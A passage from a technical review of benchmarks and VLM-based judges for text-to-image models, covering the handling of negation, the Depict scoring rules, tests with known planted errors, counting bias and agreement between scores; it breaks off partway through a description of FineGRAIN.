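Scores on the new test have risen quickly. *Look Back to Move Forward* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists a geometric mean of 63.4 for Nano Banana 2, compared with 44.6 for the original Nano Banana. People accepted only 31.0% of the original's pictures, less than its score of 44.6 might suggest, so a score of 63.4 does not mean that 63% of Nano Banana 2's pictures were fully correct.

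In the same table, the original Nano Banana scores 86.7 for verbs and its successor 56.1, but the two scores may not come from the same judge. All five of the original's scores for separate skills are identical to those from the human study. If the successor's came from the automatic judge, as the table's heading indicates, the apparent decline may only reflect how strict that judge is on verbs.

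Wang and colleagues reached 84.3 with a system that generates an image, checks each atom, and then edits the image or starts again. It submits the version with the highest geometric mean. Because the same measure selects and later grades the images, the score may include images with errors that the judge repeatedly missed.

The choice of backbone affects the score about as much as a substantial improvement in the generator. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a geometric mean of 31.8 for Qwen-Image-2512 with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, and 48.8 with InternVL3.5-38B, a VLM from another model family. Their training method raised these scores to 49.0 and 62.8. The gains were similar, at 17 and 14 points, but the trained generator's score with Qwen3-VL-8B was almost the same as the original generator's score with InternVL3.5-38B.

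## Depict: negated prompts, and whether to score the parts or the whole

GenEval 2's templates only describe what a picture should contain. Real prompts also say what to leave out, and generators often draw it anyway. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo et al., 2026) tested eleven generators on pairs of prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". For colours, 85.0% of the pictures were correct with the positive wording but only 31.3% with the negated wording. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati et al., 2026) compared pictures made from prompts with and without a negation. By its automatic measurements, six generators still drew the unwanted thing in 8% to 19% of the pairs.

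### When "yes" is the wrong answer

Several decomposed scores reward images that show an object the prompt excludes, because they treat "yes" as the right answer to every yes/no question. For the prompt "a desk with no lamp", the questions might be "Is there a desk?" and "Is there a lamp?". If the VLM gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for anything in the picture and 0.05 for anything missing from it, a correct picture averages 0.50, while a picture with both a desk and a lamp averages 0.95.

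DSG makes this assumption, and so does Soft-TIFA when it uses yes/no questions. TIFA would probably avoid the worst effect by accident, because its filter checks each question against the prompt and should drop the one about the lamp. But then no question checks for the lamp, so both pictures get the same score.

Asking "Is there no lamp?" would make "yes" the right answer again, but VLMs handle negated questions badly. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 20 of them in *NegVQA* and found that they did much worse on negated questions than on the originals. Elfatairy and colleagues compared the two wordings on 600 generated images that people had labelled. All eight VLM judges agreed less with people when the questions contained the negation, with Cohen's kappa falling by between 0.01 and 0.19.

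*EvalMuse-40K* (Han, Fan and colleagues, 2024) tried putting the expected answer into the question. Its method asks the VLM whether the answer to a question is "yes" and then whether it is "no", and combines the two probabilities. It can handle a question whose right answer is "no", but only if the right answer is already known from another source.

### Answering each question twice

Depict, which Ramos and colleagues published in October 2026, gets the expected answer from the prompt. It works in four steps, all with the same VLM:

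1. The VLM reads the whole prompt and writes yes/no questions about its details. Its instructions tell it to phrase them positively, as in "Is there a lamp?"
2. It answers each question from the picture.
3. It answers each question again from the prompt alone, without seeing the picture. The instructions for this step tell it to say what a correct picture would show, and give "a clown without a balloon" as an example in which the answer about the balloon is "no".
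4. Depict scores how well the two answers agree, averages the results and combines this average with a holistic score.

Let v_yes and v_no be the probabilities of the two answers from the picture, and t_yes and t_no those from the prompt. Ramos and colleagues compare three ways of scoring a question:

Faith = v_yes

Confirm = v_yes × t_yes

Agree = v_yes × t_yes + v_no × t_no

Faith is the rule with "yes" as the fixed answer. Confirm gives credit only when both answers are "yes". Agree also gives credit when both are "no", and it is the rule that Depict uses. For the question about the lamp, suppose that the prompt gives 0.05 for "yes" and 0.95 for "no", and that a picture without a lamp gives the same:

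| Rule | Picture without a lamp (correct) | Picture with a lamp (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Faith | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Confirm | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 |
| Agree | 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905 | 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095 |

Only Agree puts the correct picture first. Confirm takes away the credit for the unwanted lamp but gives none for leaving it out.

Some questions have no clear answer in the prompt. "Is the desk wooden?" might get 0.5 for both answers, and Agree would then give 0.5 whatever the picture showed. Depict therefore weights each question by how firmly the prompt settles it:

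w = |t_yes − t_no|

The weight is 0.90 for the lamp and 0 for the wood. With aᵢ for the Agree score of question i, the decomposed part of the score is a weighted average:

D = (sum of wᵢ × aᵢ) / (sum of wᵢ)

The formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The final score is the average of D and VQAScore. If the desk and the lamp both get 0.905 and VQAScore is 0.85, the picture scores 0.88. Ramos and colleagues chose equal weights in advance, but any weight for VQAScore between 0.32 and 0.82 would have beaten both D alone and VQAScore alone on their three sets of human ratings.

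The weighting matters much less than the Agree rule. In 55 tests, across eleven backbones and five benchmarks, the weighting raised Depict's results by only a quarter of a point out of 100 on average, probably because the prompt leaves very few questions open.

Depict needs more computation than VQAScore. On GenAI-Bench it took 0.49 seconds per picture, compared with 0.10 for VQAScore and 0.36 for Soft-TIFA. Much of that time goes into writing the questions. When Depict scores several pictures for the same prompt, it can reuse the questions and the answers from the prompt.

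### Choosing the right caption for a photograph

Ramos and colleagues tested negation on 5,914 items from NegBench, the benchmark in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025). Each item pairs a real photograph with four captions, only one of them true. A caption may affirm something ("a kitchen with a table"), deny something ("a kitchen with no people") or do both. The judge scores each caption separately and is correct on an item if the true caption scores highest. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

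CLIP-type models did little better than that in the original study. On another set of photographs, CLIP got 82% of items right when the true caption was affirmative but 3% when it was negative. Alhamoud and colleagues call this "affirmation bias" and attribute it to the models ignoring words such as "no".

The next table gives the share of correct choices when every method uses Qwen3.5-27B as its backbone. "Agree" is the decomposed part of Depict on its own.

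| Method | All items | True caption affirms | True caption denies | True caption does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TIFA | 19.1% | 48.3% | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| DSG | 34.7% | 73.1% | 10.7% | 18.1% |
| VQAScore | 84.7% | 88.5% | 84.4% | 81.0% |
| Agree | 88.3% | 91.2% | 87.0% | 86.7% |
| Depict | 86.9% | 90.3% | 86.2% | 84.3% |

Soft-TIFA does worse than chance because its errors are systematic. If a photograph shows a table, the false caption "no table" leads to the question "Is there a table?", and the answer "yes" gives the caption a high score. Captions that correctly say an object is absent get low scores for the same reason. The Soft-TIFA here is the Faith rule applied to Depict's questions, so its 19.1% is not evidence against GenEval 2.

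Another problem with DSG is that 47% of the negated captions produced no tuples when Ramos and colleagues used its tuples to write questions for Depict. The tuples list the things in a scene, with no obvious way to represent something that should be absent.

VQAScore does well because its single question contains the whole caption, including the negation. So with a modern backbone, the main obstacle for decomposed scores was the fixed "yes" rather than the VLM's inability to read a negation. Depict leads VQAScore by only about 2 points here (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 2.8), and averaging in VQAScore makes Depict slightly worse than Agree alone. The lead was larger with weaker backbones, reaching 11 points with InternVL3.5-4B.

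### Negation in generated images

NegBench tests how well a method chooses among captions for a photograph, whereas a judge of image generators has to compare images for a prompt. GenAI-Bench is closer to that task. On its prompts with negation, the Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.06 for Soft-TIFA, 0.26 for DSG, 0.53 for VQAScore and 0.60 for Depict. DSG, VQAScore and Depict rank in the same order as on NegBench, but even Depict's agreement with human ratings is only moderate.

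The 600 labelled images from Elfatairy and colleagues provide separate evidence that questions about the parts can work well for negated prompts. They asked VLMs either one question about the whole prompt or a positively worded question for each object and statement, with "yes" or "no" set in advance as the correct answer. The best VLM, Qwen3-VL-32B, had a kappa of 0.48 with the whole-prompt question and 0.74 with the separate questions. All the other VLMs did better with separate questions too.

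This comparison favours separate questions, because people had labelled the images by answering the same questions. The answer key also came from the benchmark's templates, so it was always right. Depict has to work out the key from the prompt, which can introduce errors.

### Parts or whole on the same backbone

To compare decomposed and holistic scores, Ramos and colleagues ran the main methods on Qwen3.5-27B and checked them against human ratings of three sets of generated images. RichHF, the one not yet mentioned, has 955 images with ratings of how badly each fails to match its prompt. The figures are Spearman coefficients:

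| Method | TIFA160 | GenAI-Bench | RichHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | 0.673 | 0.549 | 0.594 |
| Soft-TIFA | 0.762 | 0.546 | 0.636 |
| VQAScore | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.656 |
| Agree | 0.763 | 0.671 | 0.612 |
| Depict | 0.780 | 0.720 | 0.667 |
| Depict's lead over the best of the first three | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 95% confidence interval for the lead | −0.002 to 0.040 | 0.016 to 0.028 | −0.013 to 0.031 |

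VQAScore beats Soft-TIFA on GenAI-Bench with all eleven backbones, usually by a wide margin. Soft-TIFA beats VQAScore on TIFA160, but this result is much weaker, since it holds for only eight of the backbones and mostly by 0.03 or less. The TIFA160 guidelines are also based on counting wrong elements, which suits a decomposed score.

On GenAI-Bench, most of VQAScore's lead comes from Faith's fixed "yes". Replacing Faith with Agree on the same questions shrinks the gap from 0.15 to 0.03. Only about 3% of the questions have "no" as the right answer, but they can affect up to one prompt in six, and under Faith each one lowers the scores of correct pictures. On prompts that need only basic skills, Soft-TIFA was already close to VQAScore, at 0.66 to 0.69.

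The whole-prompt question has an advantage when everything depends on word order. On Winoground, VQAScore's group score was 75.5 and Agree's was 65.8. Very few Winoground questions have "no" as the right answer, so the fixed "yes" cannot explain this gap. Depict scored 74.5, and its difference from VQAScore could be due to chance (interval −3.8 to 1.3).

Performance also depends on how the questions are written. When Ramos and colleagues wrote them from DSG's tuples instead of directly from the prompt, the decomposed part of Depict dropped from 65.8 to 44.8 on Winoground and from 0.671 to 0.573 on GenAI-Bench. For 13% of the Winoground pairs, the tuples produced the same questions for both captions, so no VLM could have told the captions apart.

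Combining the two approaches helps because they make different mistakes. On GenAI-Bench, they ranked 19% of image pairs in opposite orders. Depict agreed with people on 60% of these pairs, compared with 53% for VQAScore and 47% for Depict's decomposed part alone.

The confidence intervals for Depict's lead on TIFA160 and RichHF include zero, so the lead may be due to chance. Combining scores can also help without Agree. A plain average of VQAScore and Soft-TIFA equalled Depict on TIFA160 (0.780) and was slightly higher on RichHF (0.675), but it did no better than VQAScore alone on GenAI-Bench and scored only 62.2% on NegBench.

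Depict's improvement over VQAScore comes mainly from pictures with low scores. People rated the 5% of pictures that Depict scored lowest as worse than the 5% that VQAScore scored lowest, while the pictures each method scored highest were about equally good. Depict may therefore be more useful for rejecting bad pictures than for choosing the best one. It also still has trouble with some hard cases. On GenAI-Bench, its coefficient was 0.72 for prompts with spatial relations, but 0.63 for those with counting and 0.57 for those that require telling similar objects apart.

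### Better backbones and trained scorers

Changing the backbone often made more difference than changing the method. The next table also includes two scorers that researchers trained specifically for judging generated images:

| Scorer | Backbone | TIFA160 | GenAI-Bench | RichHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | CLIP-FlanT5 | 0.695 | 0.553 | 0.483 |
| VQAScore | Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.658 | 0.628 | 0.607 |
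| VQAScore | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.656 |
| Depict | Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.691 | 0.630 | 0.607 |
| Depict | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.780 | 0.720 | 0.667 |
| FGA-BLIP2 (trained) | BLIP-2 | 0.760 | 0.564 | 0.512 |
| DynEval-4B (trained) | Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.802 | 0.595 | 0.546 |

On GenAI-Bench, replacing CLIP-FlanT5 with Qwen3.5-27B improved VQAScore's result by 0.145, and switching from VQAScore to Depict on the newer backbone added another 0.022. But a newer VLM is not always a better judge. VQAScore did worse on TIFA160 with Qwen3-VL-4B than with CLIP-FlanT5, and nearly every method did worse with Qwen3.8-27B than with its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B. Depict was significantly worse than VQAScore on GenAI-Bench with one unusual backbone, a version of Gemma 4 that has no separate image encoder.

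Han and colleagues trained FGA-BLIP2 on human ratings. They collected about a million annotations of 40,000 images from 20 generators and kept a quarter of the images for testing. On these test images, FGA-BLIP2 had a Spearman coefficient of 0.774, compared with 0.488 for VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5. On GenAI-Bench, its lead was only 0.011. Much of what FGA-BLIP2 learned was apparently specific to the prompts, images or raters in its own dataset.

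DynEval-4B is the stronger of the two trained scorers, but it learned from another model's judgments. *DynEval* used a much larger VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, to write and answer questions about pictures, then trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 250,000 of the results. This avoids the cost of human ratings, though the smaller model may also learn the larger one's errors.

With the same backbone, DynEval-4B scores lower than Depict on GenAI-Bench and RichHF but clearly higher on TIFA160, at 0.802 to 0.691. DynEval, like Soft-TIFA, uses separate questions, which may suit the TIFA160 guidelines. But Soft-TIFA reached only 0.667 on TIFA160 with the same backbone, so DynEval's training probably accounts for much of its lead.

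Even plain VQAScore with Qwen3-VL-4B did better than both trained scorers on GenAI-Bench and RichHF. Training can therefore produce a very good judge for one kind of data, but developers have to train again to use a newer VLM, while VQAScore and Depict can use it immediately.

### When the VLM misreads the prompt

Depict's expected answers depend on the VLM reading the prompt correctly. Suppose the VLM misses the "no" in "a desk with no lamp" and gives "yes" a probability of 0.95. Agree is then 0.095 for the correct picture and 0.905 for the picture with a lamp, the same reversal that the fixed "yes" causes. The weight does not correct this, because it is 0.90 whether the VLM's confident reading is right or wrong. VQAScore, which makes up half of the final score, may still handle the "no" correctly, but it uses the same VLM and could make the same mistake.

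To find out how often this happens, Ramos and colleagues checked the answers from the prompt on NegBench captions that contain a negation. Qwen3.5-27B answered "yes" to all 3,042 questions about things the captions affirmed. Of the 9,454 questions about things the captions negated, it got 96.8% right, including 443 that the VLM had worded negatively despite its instructions. The automatic check may have wrongly marked some of the other 304 as errors.

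An error rate of about 3% is low, but these captions make only one or two simple claims each. Gautam and colleagues also used prompts such as "no flowers are not vibrant", which means all the flowers are vibrant. The check on NegBench does not show how often a VLM would get the expected answer wrong for prompts like that or for long prompts with several exclusions.

A bias that affects both answers can be harder to notice. A VLM that tends to assume desks have lamps might report a lamp from both the prompt and the picture, although neither includes one. Depict would count this as agreement. Ramos and colleagues suggest using different VLMs for the two answers, which would make a shared bias less likely but require running two models.

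Depict can also fail when the VLM reads the prompt correctly but misreads the picture. In one NegBench example, the true caption said that there was no bottle, and the VLM correctly gave "no" as the expected answer. But when shown the photograph, it gave "yes" a probability of about 0.7, and VQAScore made the same mistake. Depict ranked the true caption third out of four.

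## Tests in which the error is known

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing a judge's scores with people's ratings. A high correlation with ratings can come largely from differences that are easy to see. Suppose an old generator draws two pictures that people rate 1 and 2, and a new one draws two that they rate 4 and 5. If a judge gives both old pictures 0.2 and both new ones 0.8, its scores have a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with the ratings. Yet the judge may have detected only that the old pictures are blurry, and its scores don't show which of each generator's two pictures is better.

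The usual sets of rated images have few images per prompt. TIFA160 has only five, from generators of very different quality, and many sets have fewer. Several research groups have therefore built tests in which they know what is wrong with each image, and they check whether the score falls when they add an error.

### Sorting images by their errors

In *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, Saxon and colleagues introduced T2IScoreScore, a test with 165 prompts and about 2,800 images, 4 to 76 per prompt. The images for each prompt are grouped by their errors, and the groups form a graph. The first group has no errors, and each step along a path adds one specific error. For a prompt that asks for a boy in a green shirt posing with some fruit, one group is missing the fruit, another has a blue shirt, and a third has both errors. The test never compares the missing-fruit group with the blue-shirt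 group, because people may disagree about which error is worse. It only compares groups on the same path, where the later group has all the errors of the earlier one and at least one more.

The researchers collected the images in three ways. For some graphs they shortened a prompt, for example by dropping the teddy bear from "a Christmas tree with lights and a teddy bear", and generated images from the shorter version. For others they sorted stock photographs and wrote a prompt to fit one group. For the rest, which are closest to a judge's real work, they generated many images from one prompt and noted the mistakes the generator had made on its own.

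The ordering measure is Spearman's rank correlation between the number of errors in an image and the judge's score, averaged over all paths. The sign is set so that 1 means the score always falls as errors increase. A path counts as 0 if the judge gives all its images the same score.

The separation measure takes two neighbouring groups, X and Y, and asks how well a single cut-off could divide their scores:

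D = max over all cut-offs s of |F_X(s) − F_Y(s)|

F_X(s) is the share of images in group X that score s or less. Suppose four correct images score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, and four with a wrong count score 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. At a cut-off of 0.7, F_X(s) is 1 for the wrong images and 0.25 for the correct ones, a difference of 0.75. No other cut-off gives a larger difference, so D is 0.75.

The table gives both measures as percentages, for all graphs and for the subset containing mistakes the generators made themselves. ALIGNScore works like CLIPScore but uses a different embedding model.

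| Score | Ordering, all | Ordering, generators' own mistakes | Separation, all | Separation, generators' own mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 71.4 | 69.3 | 90.7 | 90.3 |
| ALIGNScore | 73.9 | 62.6 | 92.8 | 87.9 |
| TIFA with mPLUG | 71.0 | 68.2 | 80.6 | 77.4 |
| TIFA with GPT-4 Vision | 77.9 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 73.7 |
| DSG with mPLUG | 70.4 | 58.4 | 78.4 | 75.1 |
| DSG with InstructBLIP | 79.0 | 62.0 | 84.2 | 71.9 |
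| DSG with GPT-4 Vision | 79.6 | 73.0 | 84.2 | 76.6 |

TIFA with mPLUG orders the images here no better than CLIPScore, although its correlation with ratings was nearly twice CLIPScore's in the original TIFA study. The strongest question-based score, DSG with GPT-4 Vision, beats CLIPScore by 8 points over all graphs but by less than 4 on the generators' own mistakes, and it takes roughly a million times as much computation. Saxon and colleagues conclude that embedding scores, which need far less computation, are sufficient or even preferable for detecting errors of this kind.

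The ordering results support a weaker version of that claim, and the separation results are hard to interpret. D ignores direction, so a judge that always scored the worse group higher would get the maximum value. D also tends to be high when groups are small. With three images in each group, which is close to the average here, random scores without ties would average 0.57. Scores from a few yes/no answers often tie, and ties lower D, so the measure probably favours CLIPScore's continuous values. The ordering measure has the opposite bias. If the error counts are 0, 1, 1 and 2, scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 get a coefficient of 1, but scores of 1, 0.51, 0.49 and 0 get only 0.95.

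The study did not test VQAScore or any decomposed score that uses probabilities, and all its VLMs date from 2024 or earlier. Its results are therefore stronger evidence against the question-based scores of that time than against question-based scoring in general.

### What a score should respond to

In *What makes a good metric?*, Ross, Hall and colleagues (2024) proposed that a score must respond to both the prompt and the image, and must not depend on known shortcuts, such as a bias towards answering "yes". A new score should also beat simple baselines and add information that existing scores lack. They tested CLIPScore, TIFA, DSG and VPEval, and none met every requirement. VPEval breaks the prompt into small checks and runs them with a VQA model, an object detector and a text reader.

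The number of questions strongly predicted all three question-based scores. On COCO captions, prompts with more questions tended to get lower scores, with Spearman correlations from −0.92 to −0.97. Ross and colleagues suggest that the questions a language model generates may be enough to infer the score, without any VQA model.

That goes too far, because long prompts are harder to draw, and even a perfect judge would give them lower scores on average. The coefficients also seem to describe group averages rather than single pictures. In the same study, a coefficient of 0.28 between prompt length and CLIPScore is statistically insignificant, which could not happen with 11,525 separate pictures. The researchers probably averaged the scores of all prompts of the same length, and did the same for the number of questions. Averaging removes the differences between pictures that a judge is supposed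 to find.

Their evidence that the scores neglect the image is also indirect, because it too relies on properties of the prompt's words. The scores were almost unrelated to how concrete or easy to picture those words are. Two controls that change the judge's input are more informative.

### Hiding or exchanging the image

In the first control, each prompt kept its questions but was paired with a random image from the collection. All the scores dropped sharply. A judge that ignored images would have given the same scores, so the VQA model does use the picture, at least enough to score it lower when it is unrelated to the prompt.

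The second control removes the image, so a language model, Flan-T5, answers the questions from their wording alone. It does almost as well as the VQA model because the answers are easy to guess. "Yes" is the right answer to 99.7% of TIFA's yes/no questions and to all of DSG's, and the first option is right in 94% of TIFA's multiple-choice questions. A program that always answered "yes" or picked the first option would score 100% with DSG and about 97% with TIFA.

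Ross and colleagues take this as a sign that the VQA model may not be strictly necessary. But a program that never sees the image gives every picture for a prompt the same score, so it cannot choose between them. The control does undermine the level of the score, because an average of 80% is not high when a program could get 97% or 100% by guessing.

One proposed remedy is to add questions whose correct answer is "no". For the picture of the cups and the teapot, one such question could be "Is the teapot blue?" A judge that always answered "yes" would then fail a known share of the questions.

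### A dog with five legs

Replacing the whole image is a crude test, since a judge only has to notice that there is no teapot. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed a single detail of something familiar, adding a leg to 91 animals, a stripe to the Adidas logo, or a row to a chessboard. They then asked five leading VLMs of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count the legs, stripes or rows.

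All five models answered every question about 66 unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, their accuracy averaged 17.05% over seven kinds of image, and was 2.12% for animals with an extra leg. Three quarters of all answers matched what is normally true of the subject, such as four legs for a puma.

The models apparently recognised the subject and gave the number they had learned for it. Vo and colleagues found that a simple classifier could read the number of legs from the output of VLMs' image encoders with 95% accuracy, so that output contained the count, but the later stages did not use it. Removing the background, which makes the subject harder to recognise, raised average accuracy to 38%. Asking the models to double-check helped very little.

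One of the questions, "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", had the form that an image judge uses. The right answer for the altered pictures was "no", but the models gave it only 25% of the time.

A judge that answers from memory makes two opposite mistakes:

| Prompt | Picture | Correct verdict | Verdict from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| a dog with four legs | four legs | pass | pass |
| a dog with four legs | five legs | fail | pass |
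| a dog with five legs | five legs | pass | fail |
| a dog with five legs | four legs | fail | fail |

In the first and last rows, the judge is right without having counted. Ratings of ordinary pictures contain mostly cases like the first row, so a judge can agree well with people and still have this fault. (If the prompt is just "a dog", no question mentions legs, and a fifth one goes unnoticed for a different reason.)

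Image generators also tend to default to the familiar version of an object. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four. A judge that relied on memory would correctly reject that picture, but it would also reject the rare picture with five rings. It therefore couldn't help someone pick the correct picture from several attempts.

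### Counting in 2026

Newer VLMs still make this mistake, though less often. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary picture and an edited copy that has a different number of some part, such as a car with six wheels. They kept most counts small so that plain miscounting would matter little, and used questions with four options because VLMs' tendency to say "yes" would have distorted answers to yes/no questions.

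Sixteen VLMs averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones, where guessing would give 25%. People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the edited ones. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most accurate model on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on edited ones. The open model Gemma-4-31B did best on edited pictures, at 64.6%. When the models were wrong about an edited picture, their answer was the usual number 77% of the time.

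The models noticed added parts more often than removed ones. They gave the usual number for 22% to 36% of the pictures with added parts, depending on how many were added, and for 64% to 67% of the pictures with parts removed, such as a dog with three legs. The 2025 models almost never noticed an extra leg, so VLMs seem to have improved most at noticing additions. But some of the new edits are more conspicuous, such as a giraffe with five heads, and this probably accounts for part of the difference.

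Alzahrani and colleagues ran most of their tests with reasoning before answering switched off. Switching it on in four open models raised accuracy on edited pictures by only 3.8 points on average. A warning that some images were altered raised accuracy by 4.3 points across all sixteen models.

The strongest models now score well above the results of 2025. ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro led with 83.6% in an October 2026 ranking for the test by Vo and colleagues, published by AnotherWrapper (2026), a website that compares AI models. However, judges of generated images mostly run on smaller open models and read off a probability without any reasoning. Even a recent backbone can do poorly on this kind of test. The sixteen models in *CounterCount* included Qwen3-VL-8B, which GenEval 2 uses as its judge, and Qwen3.5-27B, the main backbone in the tests of Depict.

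Cups on a table have no usual number, so memory should interfere less with counting "three white cups" than with counting a dog's legs. Larger numbers are a problem in both cases. On the edited pictures, accuracy fell from 69% when there were two of the part to 20% when there were seven or more. On ordinary pictures, accuracy did not fall as the number rose, presumably because the models could recall the answer, so a high score on those pictures is weak evidence that a VLM can count. In the 2023 DSG study, PaLI's answers matched people's on 67% of questions about counts in generated images, where the right answer was often not the expected one.

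### Word order and point of view

VLMs have made clearer progress on word order. The errors are also known in Winoground, where each image fits only one of two captions. Switching VQAScore from CLIP-FlanT5 to Qwen3.5-27B closed about three quarters of the gap to human performance on this test. But Winoground has been public since 2022, so its items may be in training data.

Left and right are harder to test because the words can have two meanings. *Allocentric Perceiver* (2026) describes a scene in which a bag is to the left of a man from the camera's position (the egocentric reading) but to his right from his own position (the allocentric reading), as happens when a person faces the camera.

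For the first reading, a judge only has to compare positions in the image. For the second, it has to work out which way the man is facing and reverse left and right if necessary. *SpaRRTa* (2026), a benchmark of computer-generated scenes, has a separate task for each reading and treats the second as harder, because a model must ignore where things appear in the image and infer how they are arranged from someone else's position. According to *AlloEgo-VLM* (2026), most existing methods treat spatial relations as a matter of geometry and do not address how descriptions change with perspective.

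A picture can therefore be right under one reading and wrong under the other. If a prompt asks for "a bag to the left of a man" without naming a point of view, a judge and a rater may disagree even though both have located the bag correctly. VQAScore produced this kind of disagreement in the *GenAI-Bench* study when it treated "left" as a swan's own left. Progress on the first reading may not carry over to the second, and a benchmark has to state which reading it uses before it can count a mismatch as an error. The example of the cups and the teapot avoids this problem because few people would speak of a teapot's own left.

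### A human label for every element

Pictures with a planted error show whether a judge can detect that error, but not how often the judge is wrong about the pictures that generators actually produce. Measuring that requires people to check each part of many generated pictures, as Han and colleagues did for EvalMuse-40K, the dataset on which they trained FGA-BLIP2. Three to six annotators rated each picture as a whole and marked every element of its prompt as present or absent. Half of the 4,000 prompts came from real users, and GPT-4 wrote the other half to test particular skills, such as counting and position.

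Without extra training, nine VLMs answered questions about single elements with 64% to 68% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did best. After training on the human labels, four small VLMs reached 76% to 77%, about the same as FGA-BLIP2, which scores all the elements in one pass.

The best untrained VLM was only 10 to 13 points more accurate than a program that always answered "yes" would have been. Han and colleagues also report F1 scores, which depend on how many matching elements a model finds and how many it accepts wrongly. Together with the accuracies, these scores imply that between 55% and 58% of the elements in the test were present, so such a program would have been right that often.

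By the same calculation, Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepted between 45% and 49% of the elements that people had marked as absent, but rejected only about a fifth of those that were present. Its errors were mostly in the generators' favour, as PaLI's had been in the DSG study.

Its accuracy on single elements was lower on real users' prompts (67%) than on synthetic ones (71%). When Han and colleagues averaged its answers into a score for the whole picture, the score's Spearman correlation with the overall ratings was 0.46 on real prompts and 0.61 on synthetic ones. A judge tested only on purpose-written prompts will probably do worse in practice.

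These VLMs have at most 8 billion parameters and date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones may do better on the same labels, as they did on other sets of ratings.

### How far the scores agree with one another

Scores that measure the same thing should rank the same pictures in much the same way. Ross and colleagues found medium to strong correlations among TIFA, VPEval and DSG, but mostly weak ones between these three and CLIPScore. The three also used the same language model to write their questions and the same VQA model to answer most of them, so their agreement may come partly from shared mistakes.

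A comparison from August 2026 found much less agreement. In *JoLT*, Koroglu, Jeanneret and colleagues (2026) developed a way to make very large, detailed pictures by generating overlapping tiles. To evaluate it, they computed nine scores of prompt matching on 1,600 images, most of them 4,096 pixels wide. The 200 prompts were dense; one began with a flooded hotel atrium containing a print shop, reed boats, mechanical clocks, stained-glass fish and citrus trees.

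The average Spearman coefficient between pairs of scores was 0.245. The only strong correlations were between variants of the same score, at 0.88 for DSG with and without its dependencies and 0.61 for two versions of CLIPScore. No correlation between scores from different families exceeded 0.48. Differences between VLMs cannot explain why DSG and VQAScore disagreed, because both used the same backbone, Qwen3.6-27B. Differences in difficulty between prompts do not explain the weak agreement either, since the average was almost the same, 0.249, after the researchers removed those differences.

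One of the nine, a trained scorer called LMM4LMM, had almost no correlation with any of the others (at most 0.08 in either direction), and this affected the study's result. The next table compares the new method, JoLT, with three older ones, all using the same base generator. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which people thought JoLT's picture matched the prompt better.

| Method | DSG | VQAScore | LMM4LMM | People preferring JoLT's match |
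|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEGA | 0.509 | 0.718 | 0.371 | 69.0% |
| ResDiT | 0.566 | 0.892 | 0.360 | 68.3% |
| DemoFusion | 0.588 | 0.840 | 0.356 | 48.5% |
| JoLT | 0.463 | 0.628 | 0.367 | – |

JoLT ranked last on both DSG and VQAScore, but people preferred it to two of the three other methods and showed no clear preference between it and the third. JoLT deliberately adds details that the prompt didn't mention, and these can crowd the objects it did mention. Koroglu and colleagues argue that scores that check the prompt's elements one by one penalise this, while an overall judgment does not. They include VQAScore among such scores, but it uses a single question about the whole prompt, so the difference between checking parts and judging the whole cannot be the full explanation.

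The human verdicts may not measure faithfulness alone either. The same people also chose the more appealing picture, with nearly identical results: 68.0% for JoLT against SEGA, 71.0% against ResDiT and 46.3% against DemoFusion. Perhaps they found the richer picture more attractive and so also judged it a better match for the prompt. In that case, JoLT may in fact draw fewer of the requested things, as the DSG and VQAScore results suggest. Choosing between these explanations would require labels for each element, like those in EvalMuse-40K, but the study has none.

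The low average does not mean that the scores would disagree as much on ordinary images. CLIPScore shrinks each picture to 224 pixels and cuts off long prompts, so it was working far outside its normal range. All 1,600 images also came from one base generator, FLUX.2 Klein, so the obvious differences between good and bad generators were largely absent. Those differences can raise the correlation between two judges, just as they can raise a judge's correlation with people.

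## FineGRAIN and other judges that write out a verdict

VQAScore and Depict need the probability that a VLM gives to an answer, which some companies do not release for their models. Another kind of judge works with any VLM that can write. The VLM receives the picture, usually the prompt as well, and instructions that may include a checklist or a rating scale. It may reason in words before it writes a verdict, such as "fail", or a rating, such as 7 out of 10. Developers can read any reasons it writes, but a written rating has only a few possible values, so many pictures tie.

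An early example was VIEScore, which Ku and colleagues introduced in December 2023. They gave GPT-4 Vision written instructions, and it returned a short explanation and ratings from 0 to 10 for how well a picture met its conditions and how good it looked. The overall score was the square root of the product of the two ratings, so a picture needed to do well on both to score highly.

### How FineGRAIN reaches a verdict

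Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025), in *FineGRAIN*, started from the ways in which generators fail. They used complaints from users to define 27 failure categories, among them wrong counts, swapped colours, ignored negations, garbled text and distorted anatomy. For each category they wrote 25 to 30 prompts meant to provoke that failure, and the judge checks a picture only for the failure its prompt was written to provoke. It works in three steps:

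1. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, receives the prompt and a question template for the category, and fills in the objects.
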